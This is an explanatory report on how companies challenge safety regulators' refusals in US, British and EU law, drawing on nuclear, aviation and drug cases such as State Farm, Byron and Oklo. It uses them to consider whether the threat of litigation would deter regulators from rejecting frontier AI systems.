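# Lawsuits against safety regulators' refusals, and whether the threat of them would deter the rejection of frontier AI systems

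## What happens when a safety regulator says no, and how can the company contest it?

A safety regulator is a public body that decides whether a product or activity is safe enough to go ahead. In nuclear power, aviation and medicine, a company generally needs the regulator's permission before it can start. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. When one of them refuses, the company can usually contest the decision, first before the regulator and later in court.

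Frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could come under rules of this kind. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how such rules might work, argues that governments should seriously consider them. A regulator with the power to refuse approval would have to be willing to turn down large, wealthy developers, who could then sue. Nuclear, aviation and drug regulators have faced such lawsuits many times, and their cases are the nearest thing to evidence about how a lawsuit by an AI developer would go.

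### Permission before use

Under approval regulation, nobody may sell or operate something until a regulator has agreed to it. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) traces this system to two powers. The regulator can veto a product's entry to the market or withdraw it later, and it can require the firm to run experiments before the regulator decides. Approval regulation differs from other rules that restrict entry because it ties entry to testing.

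Their model is a game between one firm and one regulator. Neither knows the product's true quality, x, though the firm has the better estimate. The firm can submit the product, pay for another experiment, or withdraw. If the regulator approves, the firm gains x and the regulator gains x minus k, so the regulator approves only when it expects quality to exceed k. Carpenter and colleagues set k above the quality either side expects at the outset, so the regulator won't approve an untested product. They find that the firm produces more information about its product than it would in an unregulated market, even though the two sides disagree only about how good the product must be.

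This game does not include a court, but the firm in it pays for experiments because it expects the regulator to refuse without them. If fear of litigation made regulators less likely to refuse, firms would probably test less too.

Banning something already in use is different because the government has to act first. Section 505 of the US drug statute, which the Social Security Administration reproduces under *P.L. 75–717* (1938), forbids anyone to put a new drug on the market unless an approval is in effect, so the drug stays off the market while the FDA deliberates. To withdraw an approval, the government must give the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing and then make a finding against the drug, which stays on the market in the meantime.

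### The forms a no can take

Suppose Tarn Power, an invented company, applies to the NRC for a licence for a small reactor. The design relies on a backup cooling system that works without pumps. Tarn has tested the system on a scale model, but the NRC's staff doubt that the results carry over to full size.

The staff can make several rounds of requests for more information without ever refusing the application. But Tarn could lose the licence just by not replying. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 2.108 Denial of application for failure to supply information*, the responsible director may deny an application if the company fails to respond within 30 days, or within whatever other time the request specifies. The company may then demand a hearing.

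Or someone on the staff may suggest, in a meeting, that Tarn withdraw and come back once it has full-scale tests. Withdrawal spares the company a public refusal and the regulator the work of writing one, but it leaves Tarn with no decision to appeal. In the game that Carpenter and colleagues describe, the firm chooses whether to withdraw, but a firm may well withdraw after a strong hint.

Under the 2023 wording of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 2.103 Action on applications*, the director may issue a notice of denial, or of proposed denial, on finding that an application does not comply with the law. The notice must state in writing the deficiencies or reasons, and the applicant's right to demand a hearing within 20 days, or longer if the notice allows.

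The NRC could instead grant the licence with conditions, such as requiring Tarn to run the reactor at half power until it finishes full-scale tests. If Tarn can repay its lenders only at full power, that condition comes close to a refusal. The notice of a proposed licence may list such conditions and restrictions, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), and the applicant may ask for a hearing at that stage too.

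Finally, a regulator can suspend or revoke a permission it has already granted. The contents list of the FDA's drug rules, *21 CFR Part 314* of the Code of Federal Regulations, has separate entries for refusing, suspending and withdrawing approval. It also has an entry for approving a drug after any of these, so these decisions need not be permanent. Here, "refusal" means a decision not to grant a licence, certificate, approval or exemption that a company has applied for. "Adverse decision" is wider and also covers suspensions, revocations and shutdown orders.

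### The ladder of challenge

If Tarn gets a formal refusal, its cheapest option is to ask the agency to reconsider. It might send new data or argue that the staff misread the old data. The weakness of this option is that the people who reconsider the refusal are often those who wrote it, or their managers.

A drug company that wants to fight a refusal must first ask the FDA to begin the formal refusal process. When the FDA finishes a review and will not approve the application as it stands, it sends a "complete response letter" setting out what is wrong. The letter is not yet a formal refusal. Under the eCFR's *§ 314.125 Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application), the formal step follows only if the company asks for a hearing on whether there are grounds for denial. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 314.200 Notice of opportunity for hearing* then requires the FDA to issue a notice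 that gives its reasons and the proposed grounds for its order.

The next step is a hearing before someone other than the staff who made the decision. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), legal and technical judges from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel preside over contested hearings. The agency's *Streamlining the NRC's Contested Hearing Process* describes them as independent. Tarn's engineers and the NRC's staff can present evidence about whether the scale-model results hold at full size, and the judges can form their own view of it. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners who head the agency.

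Hearings of this kind have often taken years. In the autumn of 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that sorts them into three tracks by complexity. It aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in about six months (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). A hearing will now start soon after the judges admit a disputed issue, while the staff are still doing their technical review. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Up & Atom*, expects the shorter deadlines to require more work early in a case but make the schedule more certain. The rule does not change the standards for getting a licence.

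The company's last option is to go to court. In the United States the usual route is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies must behave. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that the Act covers the denial of a licence, but that a court will hear the case only if the agency's action is final, meaning that it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A formal refusal of Tarn's application should meet that test once the agency has finished with it. A request for more information, or a hint that Tarn should withdraw, normally would not. A regulator that avoids formal refusals is therefore harder to sue, though not immune, since the U.S. Code's *§ 706. Scope of review* also requires courts to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld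 or unreasonably delayed.

In suits under the APA, courts cannot require a company to use the agency's internal procedures before suing unless a statute or agency rule requires it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Axon Enterprise v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Supreme Court also allowed companies to take constitutional objections to an agency's structure directly to court while the agency's own case against them was still under way.

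The APA lets people sue the federal government, but not for money damages. If Tarn wins after two years, it cannot use the Act to recover what the delay cost. This matters a good deal for any argument about deterrence, because the NRC does not have to pay for the delay.

### What a court is asked to decide

In most systems, a court would review whether the decision on Tarn's reactor was lawful and properly reasoned, not whether the reactor is safe. This is called judicial review. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, a guide to the practice in England and Wales, describes it as a challenge to how a public body reached its decision, and says that the court will not substitute what it thinks is the correct one. English courts can overturn a decision for irrationality, but the Institute for Government, a British think tank, calls this "a very high bar". The American tests differ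 in their wording and in how closely courts scrutinize decisions, but American judges are also supposed to leave the technical judgment to the agency.

A merits appeal goes further, because the tribunal may replace the regulator's decision with its own "by exercising the discretion differently", as *Appeal on the Merits* puts it. Australia has built a general system of such appeals. It grew out of reports based on the assumption, according to the Australian judge Duncan Kerr, that review on the merits would produce the preferable decision as well as a legally correct one. Before such a tribunal, Tarn could argue that the NRC had been too cautious and ask for the licence, whereas on judicial review it would have to identify a flaw in how the NRC reached or explained its refusal.

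The legal scholar Peter Cane argues in *Merits Review and Judicial Review* that the two kinds of review differ less than people often suppose, and even that merits review is plausibly "judicial review in disguise". He has a point, at least in hard cases, because a judge who asks whether a regulator gave good enough reasons for distrusting a cooling test has to think about the test itself. But the formal difference still determines what the company can win, and a court conducting judicial review seldom grants a licence.

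The burden of proof, which people easily confuse with the standard of review, determines who must show what before the regulator. Under approval regulation, the applicant usually carries it. When the NRC agreed in October 2026 to let companies rely on data from government demonstration reactors, it still required applicants to demonstrate compliance, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must also identify differences between the demonstration reactor and their own that could affect safety. So Tarn has to show that its cooling system works at full size, and the staff can refuse approval without showing that the system would fail.

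The standard of review is how closely a court examines the regulator's findings and reasons. In court, Tarn is challenging the NRC's decision, and the NRC has to defend what it wrote. Tarn could therefore win without ever having proved its reactor safe, because the refusal ignored half of its test data. It could also lose even if the reactor is safe, because the staff's doubts were reasonable on the evidence they had.

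### Stay, vacate, remand

Courts can make three main orders in these cases. A stay suspends a decision while the case is heard. The APA, as quoted in Mondaq's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*, allows a court to postpone the date on which an agency's action takes effect. The party asking for this must show, among other things, that it is likely to win. A stay is very useful to a company with a running reactor whose licence the NRC has just suspended. It does little for Tarn, which has never had a licence and would still not have one if the refusal were paused.

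A court can vacate an agency's decision, which cancels its legal effect, and remand the matter, which sends it back to the agency. American courts commonly do both at once, and Hite (2025), in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, notes that courts regard vacating a decision as the ordinary remedy under the APA. Sometimes they remand without vacating, and the refusal stays in force while the agency repairs its reasoning. If a court vacates and remands the NRC's refusal, Tarn's application is pending again, and the NRC may approve it or refuse it again on better grounds.

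American lawyers disagree about whether a court may vacate an agency's action for everyone or only for the parties who sued. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains the dispute, which intensified after the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). The dispute mostly concerns general regulations and matters much less for a refusal addressed to a single company.

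### Who sues over what

Now suppose the NRC grants Tarn its licence. Tarn has no reason to go to court, but residents downstream, a rival energy company, or a group that campaigns against nuclear power might. In general, companies sue over refusals and other people sue over approvals.

To sue in a federal court, a plaintiff needs "standing", which means a concrete injury of its own that the decision caused and that a ruling would probably put right. A company that has just lost its route to market can easily show this. People who sue on behalf of the public interest often have difficulty, as the Congressional Research Service observes. For example, anti-abortion doctors and medical groups sued the FDA over its approval of mifepristone, a drug used in abortions. They won in part in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court stayed those courts' orders in April 2023, according to the case history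 in a *Conditional Cross Cert Petition* (2023). In June 2024 the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing.

Suing a regulator for doing nothing is harder still. Courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action against a third party. Tarn could challenge an NRC order to shut down its reactor, but neighbours who sued to make the NRC shut it down would first have to overcome that presumption.

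The NRC's hearing rules are also open to people whose interests a licence affects, and opponents of nuclear power have used them energetically. But people whom a mistaken approval will harm may not find out for years, whereas a refused applicant always knows that it has lost something and usually knows how much.

The ladder exists to correct mistaken refusals. If Tarn's cooling system works and the staff misread the tests, a hearing may well correct the error. But a sound refusal can lead to the same hearing and the same court. An official who expects to spend the next two years defending a refusal might instead ask for another round of data or approve with a condition. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, which here means that a regulator issues fewer justified refusals because it expects a lawsuit.

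## What must a regulator show for its refusal to survive in court?

How much an official should fear a lawsuit depends on how hard it is to defend a sound refusal. The rule is broadly the same in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Where the law makes the applicant prove safety, the regulator does not have to prove danger, but it must address the applicant's evidence. The three systems differ mostly in how closely judges examine the regulator's reasoning and how far the regulator can repair it afterwards.

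### The arbitrary-and-capricious test

Under the APA, American courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". That sounds like an easy test for an agency to pass, and courts once more or less treated it as one. The legal scholar Amy Wildermuth (2026) recounts a 1935 case, older than the APA, in which a manufacturer challenged Oregon's standards for fruit and vegetable containers. The Supreme Court upheld the standards for reasons it came up with itself, such as helping buyers judge the condition of berries, without needing the regulator's own.

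The modern test is much more demanding. Justice Byron White set it out in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety. In 1977 the government had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 the makers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, most of which people could detach and leave off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that it could no longer predict much benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion. It withdrew the rule, and insurers sued.

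White wrote that a court may not substitute its judgment for the agency's, but that the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. It also fails if its reasoning runs counter to the evidence, or is too implausible to explain by expertise or a difference of view.

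The highway agency had ignored an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, but the agency had not written a sentence about that option. All nine justices agreed on this point.

The justices split five to four over the belts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The agency doubted that this would hold for the general public, because the surveyed drivers were unusual and their cars would not start with the belt undone. White accepted this doubt as the kind of question on which judges should be most hesitant to intrude. But he found that the agency had overlooked that an automatic belt, once reattached, protects its user until it is detached again, whereas a manual belt must be fastened on every trip. Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought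 the agency's explanation was adequate, "while by no means a model".

The NRC's doubt about Tarn's cooling system is of the same kind, because it concerns whether results from one setting apply in another. White accepted that data often fail to settle a question and that an agency may act on serious uncertainty, but he held that it may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'". It must explain the available evidence and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more. That last requirement is probably less strict for a regulator that refuses a licence, because the applicant is responsible for finding more evidence.

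When an agency decides after a hearing on a formal record, its factual findings also need substantial evidence, meaning enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. (In drug law, the phrase means the trial evidence that a company must supply to the FDA.) The bar for an agency's findings is low. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a dispute over disability benefits, the Supreme Court held that an expert's testimony about available jobs could meet it even though the expert refused to share the underlying data. A regulator that refuses an application may need no evidence of danger, because a gap in the applicant's evidence can support a finding that the applicant has not shown safety.

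A statute can put the burden of proof on the applicant, as US tobacco law does. The FDA must reject a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that allowing its sale is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", so the applicant loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The FDA faces a stricter test when it denies a drug company even a hearing, as it did to Vanda Pharmaceuticals. The company's evidence must then be "conclusively deficient".

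Courts have varied in how strictly they apply these requirements. Wildermuth describes a fairly relaxed Supreme Court in the 2000s and a more demanding one from 2019, when it rejected as contrived the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices blocked an air-pollution plan for 23 states. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. The majority found that the Environmental Protection Agency had offered no reasoned response (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, *Summer 2026 Update*, 2026). The four dissenters thought the agency's methods did not depend on the number of states. A year later, a unanimous Court largely upheld the FDA's refusals in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*.

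Wildermuth sees no clear signal of how strict the Court will be next. She suggests that the justices were troubled by a made-up reason in the census case and a rushed timetable in the pollution case, the two cases in which they were strict. If she is right, a regulator that refuses a licence for one reason and writes down another is more likely to lose in court than one whose analysis is merely thin.

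Scholars also disagree about whether the duty to give reasons does much good. Pierce argues in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the Supreme Court should keep a strong version of it. Others have long complained that judges can bend the test to suit their politics. Wildermuth cites Richard Revesz's 1997 study of 250 decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Even Pierce once thought the study raised serious questions about whether the duty could serve its purpose.

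### Reasons given at the time

A court judges a refusal on the reasons the agency gave when it refused. Lawyers call this the *Chenery* rule, after two Supreme Court decisions of the 1940s about the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the first, from 1943, the justices declined to uphold the commission's order on a ground it had raised only in the litigation. The Supreme Court (2025) restated the rule in *Wages and White Lion*, explaining that Congress entrusts such judgments to the agency, so a court would intrude on the agency's job if it upheld a decision on a ground the agency never considered.

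Under the rule, a regulator may be unable to defend a refusal in court with reasons it left out of the refusal letter. In *State Farm*, lawyers defending the highway agency's decision raised reasonable objections to compulsory airbags, including the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. White disregarded these objections because they were not the agency's own reasons. The applicant is also limited to the record as it stood at the time of the refusal, so Tarn could not win its case with a test it finished later.

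Under the change-of-position doctrine, a court first asks whether the agency has changed an existing policy, for instance by dropping a decades-old practice. If it has, the agency must show that it knows it is changing course, give good reasons, and take account of any serious reliance on the old policy. According to the 2025 opinion's summary, which Hickman and colleagues reprint, the new reasons need not be better than the old ones, and the agency usually need not justify the change in more detail than it would a new policy.

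The first question can decide the case, because an agency whose earlier guidance was vague has no clear position to depart from. This gives regulators an awkward incentive to be vague, since telling applicants plainly which tests will satisfy them adds legal risk. Wildermuth also finds the doctrine hard to apply to guidance, because guidance is supposed to leave the agency free to decide otherwise.

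An agency may make a mistake in a refusal that it would have issued anyway. The APA requires courts to take "due account" of whether an error did any harm. On a broad reading, that would let a court uphold any flawed refusal that the agency would have repeated, and *Chenery* would have little effect. But some judges had read *Chenery* and later cases as requiring them to send a decision back to the agency unless the law compelled the same result.

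In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that second view and was wary of the first. A court need not send a decision back to the agency when only one of many factual findings is unsound, or when the error clearly had no bearing on the outcome. But the justices endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's older formulation that a decision resting on a bad reason should generally go back, even if the agency will very possibly reach the same result. They declined to give a complete answer, and *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) notes that the boundaries of the harmless-error rule remain unclear.

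### Predictions and scientific judgment

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court decided a case about nuclear waste. The NRC had drawn up a table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of reactor fuel, to use whenever it licensed a plant. The table assumed that permanently buried waste would release nothing harmful. An environmental group sued and won in the appeals court, but the Supreme Court reversed 8–0. O'Connor (1983), in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, held that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

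Courts have a practical reason to defer to an agency's forecasts. A judge can check the width of a pipe against the record, but no record can settle whether an unbuilt repository will stay sealed for thousands of years. A judge who rejected the NRC's forecast could only replace it with a forecast by someone with less training. In *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, Adler (2021) describes judicial deference as arguably at its peak on scientific and highly technical matters.

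The NRC won partly because it had acknowledged the uncertainty about buried waste and offset its optimistic assumption with cautious ones elsewhere in the table, rather than simply invoking science. The court's deference protected a decision that favoured nuclear power, but the reasoning does not depend on which side the decision favours. An agency that makes a pessimistic forecast about Tarn's cooling system should get the same deference.

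The Court moved further towards deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned the environmental review of a proposed project. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) reports that the justices ruled 8–0 that courts owe agencies "substantial" deference over such reviews. It is unclear how far this helps a regulator that refuses a licence, because the statute in that case requires agencies to study environmental effects, not to reach any particular result. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) also leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standards, modified them or announced new ones.

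### What *Loper Bright* took away

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case brought by herring fishers who objected to paying for government-required observers on their boats. Six justices held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's view, especially where it draws on technical knowledge.

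The ruling left in place the deference on facts and policy that the APA requires. If Congress has given an agency discretion, the court decides how far it extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it. So it matters how the NRC words its refusal. If the staff write that the statute requires full-scale tests of every new cooling system, a judge will interpret the statute independently and may disagree. But the judge will defer if the staff explain why Tarn's scale tests did not persuade them.

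Later decisions mostly fit this pattern. In *Jazz Pharmaceuticals v. Kennedy* (June 2025), a court interpreted the key statutory language itself and upheld the FDA. According to Wagner's slides on recent litigation, judges in an October 2025 securities case still deferred to the regulator's expert, data-driven judgment in a technical area. The Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana* decision narrowed judicial review of asylum rulings, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court’s 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026).

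The larger change of 2026 concerned whether the government has a power at all. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* the Court struck down tariffs that the president had imposed under an emergency statute allowing him to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that such a sweeping power needs clear authorization from Congress. Wildermuth expects disputes about statutes to be mainly about the limits of what Congress has delegated. A regulator that has derived its power to refuse licences from an old and general statute could lose before any judge reads its technical reasons, while one with an express power faces little risk from this change.

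The Court also held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling does not change the test for a refusal, but it makes it easier for a president to pressure the heads of similar agencies. Companies are therefore more likely to accuse a regulator of giving technical reasons for a political decision.

### Irrationality in Britain

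English courts trace their equivalent test to a 1947 case about a cinema in Wednesbury. The local council had allowed it to open on Sundays on condition that it admitted nobody under fifteen. The Court of Appeal upheld the condition, and Lord Greene said that judges could intervene only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have reached it.

Judges now also look for serious errors of logic or method. In a case brought by the Law Society in 2018, the High Court quashed a cut in criminal defence lawyers' fees, partly because the government had relied on a faulty statistical analysis. This is close to the American requirement of a rational connection between the facts and the decision, though English courts still start from a position more forgiving to the regulator. The tribunal that hears appeals against the telecoms regulator Ofcom used to decide them on the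 merits, but since 2017 it has had to apply the same principles as the courts.

Courts give expert regulators extra leeway. In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency*, the agency had cut a Severn estuary fisherman's permitted salmon catch to 30 a year or fewer. The trial judge thought the science did not support the agency's view that his catch was harming stocks in the River Wye. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2016, holding that judges should defer more to an expert regulator on scientific and predictive questions. Mott, the fisherman, won on a different point, because such a severe restriction without compensation breached his property rights.

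Companies in Tarn's position often do better with other grounds, such as an unfair procedure, a mistake of law, or a failure to consider something the law required the regulator to consider. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although statutes often do. A regulator can also clarify its reasons in a witness statement, though judges are suspicious of statements that supply new ones. Under the *Chenery* rule, an American agency has less freedom to add to its reasons after the decision.

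### Manifest error in the European Union

The EU's courts allow EU institutions a margin of judgment on complex technical and economic questions. They intervene when they find factual mistakes, misuse of power, breaches of procedure, or a "manifest error of assessment". *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) made review for manifest error considerably stricter than the phrase suggests.

Tetra Laval, the group behind Tetra Pak cartons, wanted to merge with Sidel, a French maker of plastic-bottling machines. The European Commission prohibited the merger in 2001, predicting that Tetra Laval would use its dominance in cartons to gain control of the bottling-equipment market. A lower court annulled the prohibition, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had gone beyond looking for manifest errors. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It held that judges must check whether the evidence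 is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion.

The Court added that the quality of the evidence matters especially when a forecast depends on a long and uncertain chain of cause and effect. This is nearly the opposite of *Baltimore Gas*, where uncertainty about the future was a reason for judges to defer to the agency.

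The difference is partly in who bears the burden of proof. Under merger law the Commission had to show that the deal would harm competition, and in 2023 the Court of Justice confirmed, in *Commission v CK Telecoms*, that it must show that harm is more likely than not. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the EU has to show that the medicine is safe and effective. If the Commission refuses, its evidence has to be capable of supporting a doubt about the medicine, which is much easier than supporting a prediction of harm.

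Even so, the regulator must give the applicant's evidence a proper hearing. In 1991 the Court of Justice ruled on a Munich university's request to import a Japanese electron microscope free of duty. The Commission had refused the exemption, saying that European firms made an equivalent. The Court found the decision invalid because the Commission's expert group lacked the necessary technical knowledge, the university had had no chance to put its case, and the Commission had given inadequate reasons. It held that an institution with wide discretion must examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially.

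### One letter, three reasons

Suppose the NRC refuses Tarn's licence in a letter that gives three reasons.

- **Scaling:** Water may circulate more slowly in the full-size system than the scale model suggests. Tarn's correction for size relies on friction measurements from much narrower pipes, and the staff explain why its answer to this objection does not satisfy them.
- **Earthquakes:** "Substantial uncertainty remains" about how the system would perform after an earthquake. The letter leaves it at that, although Tarn had submitted a long report on tests with a shaking table.
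- **Full-scale testing:** Tarn has not tested the system at full size. Two years earlier, NRC guidance had stated that a scale model and a validated computer model would be enough, and Tarn planned its programme around that. The letter does not mention the guidance.

No EU body licenses reactors, so for this comparison we have to imagine that one does, and that both it and a British regulator send the same letter under the same burden of proof.

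The scaling reason should survive everywhere. The staff have identified a gap in Tarn's evidence, considered Tarn's reply and explained why the gap remains. American judges would treat this as technical judgment, and English judges would allow for the regulator's expertise. EU judges might check the underlying measurements more closely, but those measurements are capable of supporting the doubt if the letter describes them correctly.

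The earthquake reason would fail in the United States because the regulator cited uncertainty without addressing the main evidence on the subject. The NRC's lawyers could not fix this by telling the court that the staff had read the report and found the shaking too gentle. The reason would also fail in the EU courts in Luxembourg, where the evidence behind a decision has to be complete and an institution generally cannot give its reasons for the first time in court. It would probably fail in England too, but a judge there might accept a witness statement as clarification if notes from the time showed that the staff had studied the report and rejected it.

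The full-scale testing reason would probably fail in all three systems, because the regulator departed from a clear position without admitting it. American courts would apply the change-of-position doctrine. English courts expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, and EU courts expect an institution to explain a departure from its own guidelines. Tarn still would not be entitled to a licence on the strength of a scale model. The NRC could have avoided the problem by acknowledging the old guidance, explaining why it had changed its mind, and considering what Tarn had spent in reliance on that guidance. If the NRC had written only that scale tests "may be" enough, Tarn's argument would be weak in all three systems.

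If a court rejects the earthquake and full-scale testing reasons, the refusal might still stand on the scaling reason. An English court must normally withhold a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the errors. EU courts generally leave a decision in place if one sound ground is enough to justify it. An American court would ask whether the NRC had treated the scaling problem as sufficient by itself. If the letter did not separate the three reasons, the court might well send the decision back to the NRC. If the staff had written, and meant, that they would refuse the licence on the scaling problem alone, Tarn would have to defeat the scaling reason, where judges are most inclined to defer to the regulator.

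## How have nuclear licensees fought refusals?

Few companies have used these rules to challenge the NRC. The agency rarely refuses a reactor licence formally, because applicants in trouble tend to redesign, supply more data or withdraw. Those that did fight a refusal did so mostly within the agency. Honeywell beat the NRC in court, but the agency refused the company again four months later.

### From the staff to the court of appeals

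A licensing board would hear Tarn's challenge to a refusal. The board normally consists of one lawyer and two technical experts, and it can decide the dispute afresh. Until 1991, a separate appeal board sat between the licensing board and the commissioners.

A company that loses before the commissioners can challenge the NRC's final licensing order in court. Under a 1950 statute known as the Hobbs Act, these challenges skip the trial courts and go straight to a federal court of appeals, which hears no witnesses and works from the agency's record. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners* defended this arrangement in 1984, in a case about a Florida reactor. It quoted an earlier court, which had found that including trial courts would make five levels of review and concluded, "This is too much." The Supreme Court sided with the government the next year.

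Each level of review looks less closely at the facts than the one below it. In Honeywell's case, the licensing board examined the staff's refusal from scratch. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* in that case explains that the commissioners would overturn the board's factual findings only if they were "not even plausible" on the record. The court of appeals generally gives the NRC's licensing decisions "the highest judicial deference". A company with a good technical argument therefore has its best chance before the licensing board.

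### Few formal refusals

Applicants usually learn of serious objections long before a decision. In October 1964 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, concluded that Bodega Head, a site near the San Andreas fault in California, was unsuitable for a reactor. Pacific Gas and Electric withdrew its application within days. In October 2009 the NRC's staff told Westinghouse that it had not shown that the building around its AP1000 reactor could bear the required loads. Westinghouse changed the design, and the NRC approved the new version in 2011.

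The last big wave of applications went much the same way. Between 2007 and 2009, companies filed 18 applications for combined licences, which cover both building and running a reactor. The NRC granted eight, and the applicants withdrew or suspended the other ten. Cheap natural gas had made most of those ten uneconomic, so they should not be counted as refusals. But a licensing board had already ruled against one of them, for Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, in 2012, because the French utility EDF owned the applicant and the law barred foreign-owned companies from holding a licence. The commissioners let the ruling stand.

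Regulators seem to have formally refused no more than a handful of reactor licences in half a century. The best-known recent refusal was to Oklo, a Californian start-up whose chairman at the time was Sam Altman of OpenAI. In March 2020 Oklo applied to build a 1.5-megawatt reactor in Idaho. The regulator's staff asked for more information about possible accidents and about which parts of the plant counted as safety equipment. In January 2022 they denied the application under the rule on applicants who fail to supply information. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo was free to apply again.

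Oklo does not appear to have demanded a hearing or sued. Later that year it sent the NRC a plan for a new application. A lawsuit would probably have failed, because the staff had refused over gaps in Oklo's evidence, the kind of reason courts are most likely to accept. Oklo also needed the same staff to review whatever it submitted next.

In August 2026 its Groves test reactor in Texas reached first criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). Groves belongs to a pilot programme in which the Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, authorizes the reactors.

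The NRC has refused so few applications that it is hard to tell whether it is reluctant to refuse or whether applicants fix or abandon weak applications first. The agency can easily ask for more data instead of refusing, and because it bills applicants by the hour for its reviews, the company pays for much of the extra work.

### Byron

An NRC licensing board refused the Byron licences against the advice of the agency's staff. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, had applied in 1978 to operate two reactors it was building there, near Rockford, Illinois. The Rockford League of Women Voters and two other local groups opposed the licences.

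In early 1982, with much of the plant complete, an NRC team inspected it in depth. The NRC lawyer James Fitzgerald (1985) sent the appeal board's final decision to the commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*. According to that decision, the team saw no serious construction defects, but the contractors had been careless about testing and certifying the people who inspected their work. If those inspectors were incompetent, they could have missed defects, and the NRC team could not recheck everything itself.

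Edison responded with a reinspection programme. Properly certified inspectors repeated the work that a sample of the original inspectors had done in their first ninety days. An original inspector passed if the new one agreed with at least 95% of his decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions. The pass mark for subjective matters (here, judging welds by eye) was 90%. If an inspector failed, Edison checked his next ninety days of work. If he failed again, it checked all his remaining work of that kind and enlarged the sample of inspectors by half.

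According to Commonwealth Edison's appeal brief (1984), NRC staff testified at hearings in spring 1983 that Byron had been built properly. After a former inspector, John Hughes, came forward, the board reopened the case to examine, among other things, whether the electrical contractor, Hatfield, had given inspectors the answers before they resat exams. In August it also questioned NRC investigators in closed session, over the objections of Edison and its opponents.

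The board refused the licences on 13 January 1984, when it had only a preliminary report on the reinspections. The final results arrived the following month. The board worried mainly about the inspectors at Hatfield and at Hunter, the piping contractor. Other contractors had similar weaknesses, but all their work was being rechecked. The board stressed that it had not found Edison "institutionally unable or unwilling" to run a reliable programme.

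Edison appealed within weeks. Its lawyers asked for 120 pages to make their case, instead of the usual 70, and the appeal board allowed 80 (NRC, *Memorandum and Order*, 1984). They argued that the licensing board had ignored the weight of the evidence and had been swayed by what it heard in private. They added that if the evidence was incomplete, the board should have asked for more instead of refusing the license.

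That last argument succeeded. The appeal board held that the licensing board had been right to withhold a licence on the evidence it had, because there was legitimate doubt about whether the plant was properly built. But the licensing board should have waited for the final results before refusing, so the appeal board sent the case back for another hearing.

At that hearing Edison could show that every inspector in the sample had passed the 95% test, but five fell below 90% on welds. Four of the five had done no later work that Edison could check, so it tested other inspectors in their place, and they passed. The fifth, from a testing laboratory, failed a second time. Edison rechecked the rest of his work that it could reach and sampled the work of all his colleagues who had inspected accessible welds, and the colleagues passed.

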